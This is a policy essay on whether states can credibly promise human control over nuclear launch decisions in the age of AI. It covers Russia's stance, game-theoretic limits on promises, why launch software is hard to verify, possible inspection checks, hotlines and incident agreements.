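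The sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" comes from Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The leaders of the five nuclear states in the NPT repeated it on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

A treaty seems a long way off. The Straits Times explained in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) that China has little reason to accept limits on its arsenal of more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000. That argument doesn't apply to human control, which would restrict a small arsenal no more than a large one, so AI may be an easier subject for the three countries to discuss.

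### What Russia has promised

Russia has agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought and has agreed to a dialogue about nuclear risks, but it has not promised that a human will make the decision to launch. The closest it has come is a 2024 interview in which General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, said that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical" because Russia had not fully studied AI even for routine tasks. His statement describes the present state of the technology and does not commit Russia to anything.

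In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". In November 2026, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the text explicitly excludes military uses, according to Vedomosti.

Russia could probably make the Lima promise without dismantling Perimeter, since by most accounts duty officers make the final decision. Su and colleagues report a suspicion that Russia wants to preserve the chance of a strategic advantage. Russia may also not want to discuss its command system with anyone.

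| State | Promise of human control over nuclear use | UN resolution of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper of 2022, Lima statement of 2024 | Against |
| Britain and France | Joint paper of 2022 | Against |
| China | Lima statement of 2024 | Not among the opponents |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit text on military AI | Not among the opponents |
| India | No clear official position | Not among the opponents |
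| Russia | None, apart from remarks such as Karakaev's | Against |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position | Against |

### What a promise is worth

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, each state kept human control only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A promise would help if it raised that estimate. But the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that players may make such promises even when they don't intend to keep them. In this game, State A gets 3 if it automates while B keeps human control, but only 2 if both automate. So even a government that has decided to automate wants its rival to keep human control, and it will promise to do the same if that helps.

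Suppose B puts the chance that A will keep human control at 60 per cent, which is too low for B to hold back. If every government would sign the promise whatever it intended, A's signature would not change B's estimate. If half of the governments that meant to automate would refuse to sign, A's signature would raise B's estimate to 75 per cent, and B would hold back. A refusal rate of just over a quarter would be enough. Some governments might refuse because they feared that a defector would expose them, or because their own officers would take the promise seriously.

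Inspections have the same effect as refusals. In this example, an inspection with slightly more than a one-in-four chance of finding a hidden system would be enough to make B hold back, even if everyone signed. If B's estimate had started at 30 per cent, the chance would have to be almost four in five. Weak inspections are therefore most useful between states that already have some trust in each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, no estimate would be high enough to make B hold back.

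The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons, partly because it thought they had little military use, so it gave up almost nothing by joining. The convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

In another precedent, the United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their missiles at each other. The targets, like a launch rule, were data in a computer, and crews could have restored them within minutes. Neither side could see which targets the other had entered, and neither took its missiles off alert because of the agreement.

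### Why software is hard to verify

Arms treaties have mostly limited things that are large and slow to build. A silo takes months to dig, and satellites can photograph it. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile. A big early-warning radar cannot be moved or hidden. In 1983, American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

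Inspectors of launch software would have none of these advantages. A state could show them one program and run another, keep a second system in a bunker they did not know about, or change the launch rule after they left. Even an honest state could not prove that it had hidden nothing. Horowitz expects some uncertainty to remain about how autonomous any system is, because autonomy is "not directly observable".

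Cryptography would solve only part of the verification problem. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of its launch software. The rival could later use it to check whether the software had changed, without learning what the software did. But the rival would still need to know that the fingerprint came from the program connected to the missiles.

### What inspectors could check instead

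Inspectors could learn more from the people and equipment around the software than from the software itself. No nuclear states are known to have agreed to such checks on launch systems, so how well they would work is unknown.

| Check | What it could show | How the owner could cheat | What inspectors would learn about weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation: only a person can connect the warning computers to the launch transmitter | No machine can send an order from this site | A hidden link, or a second site | Which cables and transmitters to destroy |
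| Two-person procedures: two officers must act together to launch | People still operate the missiles | Automate the order that the officers receive | Crew numbers, shift changes and launch times |
| Exercises with foreign observers | Whether leaders take part, and how long they need | Use the automatic mode only in a real crisis | How fast the system is and which backups it uses |
| Staffing: rosters, training and housing | Whether watch officers still do the job | Keep the officers for show | Where the most important people work and sleep |

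Physical separation is the most direct check because it concerns the connection that turns a warning computer into a launch system. Two-person procedures are less informative. Officers are expected to turn their keys within seconds of receiving a valid order, and they may not know whether a president or a program sent it. A command rocket like Perimeter's can also send the order straight to the missiles. Inspectors would therefore have to examine where launch orders originate as well as where they are received.

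Foreign intelligence services could monitor a state's exercises, even uninvited, for signs of whether a human decides on launches. If launch orders regularly came within a few seconds of a simulated warning, no leader could have considered them. The state could program a delay to hide this, but it would then have to practise with a slower system than the one it meant to use.

If each of the four checks had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden system, together they would have a 76 per cent chance. The real figure would be lower, because a single well-hidden link could defeat several checks. Still, a cheating state would have to deceive its own officers as well as the inspectors, and any of them might talk.

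The right-hand column of the table shows the main reason states would refuse. An inspector who confirms that a person has to close a switch also learns which room an attacker would need to destroy. States that fear decapitation would have the most to lose from the visit, and they also have the strongest reason to automate because of that fear. Horowitz adds that disclosure might help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and that the United States would be reluctant to help China in this way.

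Scientists working on a similar problem with warheads have designed instruments that measure a warhead behind a screen and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors can confirm it is genuine without learning how it works. A command post has no single property to measure. Its owner could instead let inspectors choose one room at random to inspect, or show them a retired post of the same type, but either would prove less.

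### Notice, hotlines and time to decide

States can reduce the risk of a mistaken launch without knowing what is in each other's software. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. This helps only if the notice reaches the people watching the sensors. Norway had told Russia that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. With an automated launch system, someone would need to enter each notice in its rules. That creates a new danger, because a system set to ignore an announced launch might also ignore an attack made at the same time.

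A hotline could persuade a leader that a single incoming missile was a mistake, but it would not affect an automated launch system unless the person who answered could switch the system off within minutes. A hotline also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could fail in the same way.

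Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set procedures for ships and aircraft that met at close quarters. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". States that joined the new agreement would tell each other about the AI-enabled systems they had deployed, and would have a forum for explaining accidents. Without such a forum, a government whose drone had flown into a rival's airspace by mistake would find it hard to show that the software was at fault.

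Such an agreement would work best in peacetime, as Horowitz concedes. It would not reveal or limit an automated launch system, but it could prevent some of the incidents that lead to a crisis, when a leader would be most likely to switch such a system on.

He also suggests that states could share safety methods that do not improve military performance. His model is the permissive action link, a code lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without authority. Nobody has worked out what the equivalent for AI would be. Stafford and his co-authors warned that safety methods could backfire by tempting leaders to switch a machine on.

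Giving leaders more time would do more to remove the reason for automating nuclear command. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president who did not intend to launch before the first warheads landed would have hours to decide instead of seven minutes. The government would have to accept losing most of its silo missiles, and would need submarines and leaders able to survive the attack.

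A state can also store warheads away from its missiles, as China did for decades. Inspectors could check this, unlike a launch rule. But in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and each would see the other doing it. States with submarines could avoid this by storing only the warheads of their land-based missiles and leaving those missiles unarmed during a crisis.

None of these measures would attract every nuclear state. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to give up automatic launch. An agreement might therefore bind the United States and China but not North Korea.

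### Whether the promise is too easy

Sceptics say that governments gave up nothing by promising human control, because none of them wanted to automate the decision anyway. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, granted that the Lima statement might sound obvious but called it "the first kind of nuclear agreement" between the United States and China. This is a slight exaggeration, since in 1998 the two countries agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other.

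Some people have wanted to automate nuclear command, including the designers of the Soviet automatic trigger and, more recently, Lowther and McGiffin. An official who opposes the next such proposal can now point out that it would break a public promise to keep humans in control. It is also easier to agree on a ban before anyone has a system to give up.

A harder objection to answer is that the promise does not cover decision support. Kimball calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by algorithms. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, two specialists on nuclear policy, think such promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and rules.

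The 2022 wording partly meets this objection, because it includes actions that inform the decision. A complete ban on AI in decision support would be a mistake if better software could expose false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980. The promise at least rules out the most dangerous arrangement, in which nobody can stop a mistaken order before it goes out.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. One safeguard might be a rule that leaders always see at least two options and the raw sensor reports. Another might be regular drills that include some deliberately false warnings, to find out how often people reject the software's recommendations. A government could do this on its own, without revealing anything to a rival. Su and colleagues similarly suggest that each state's reviews of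 its nuclear safeguards should cover the ways AI could fail.
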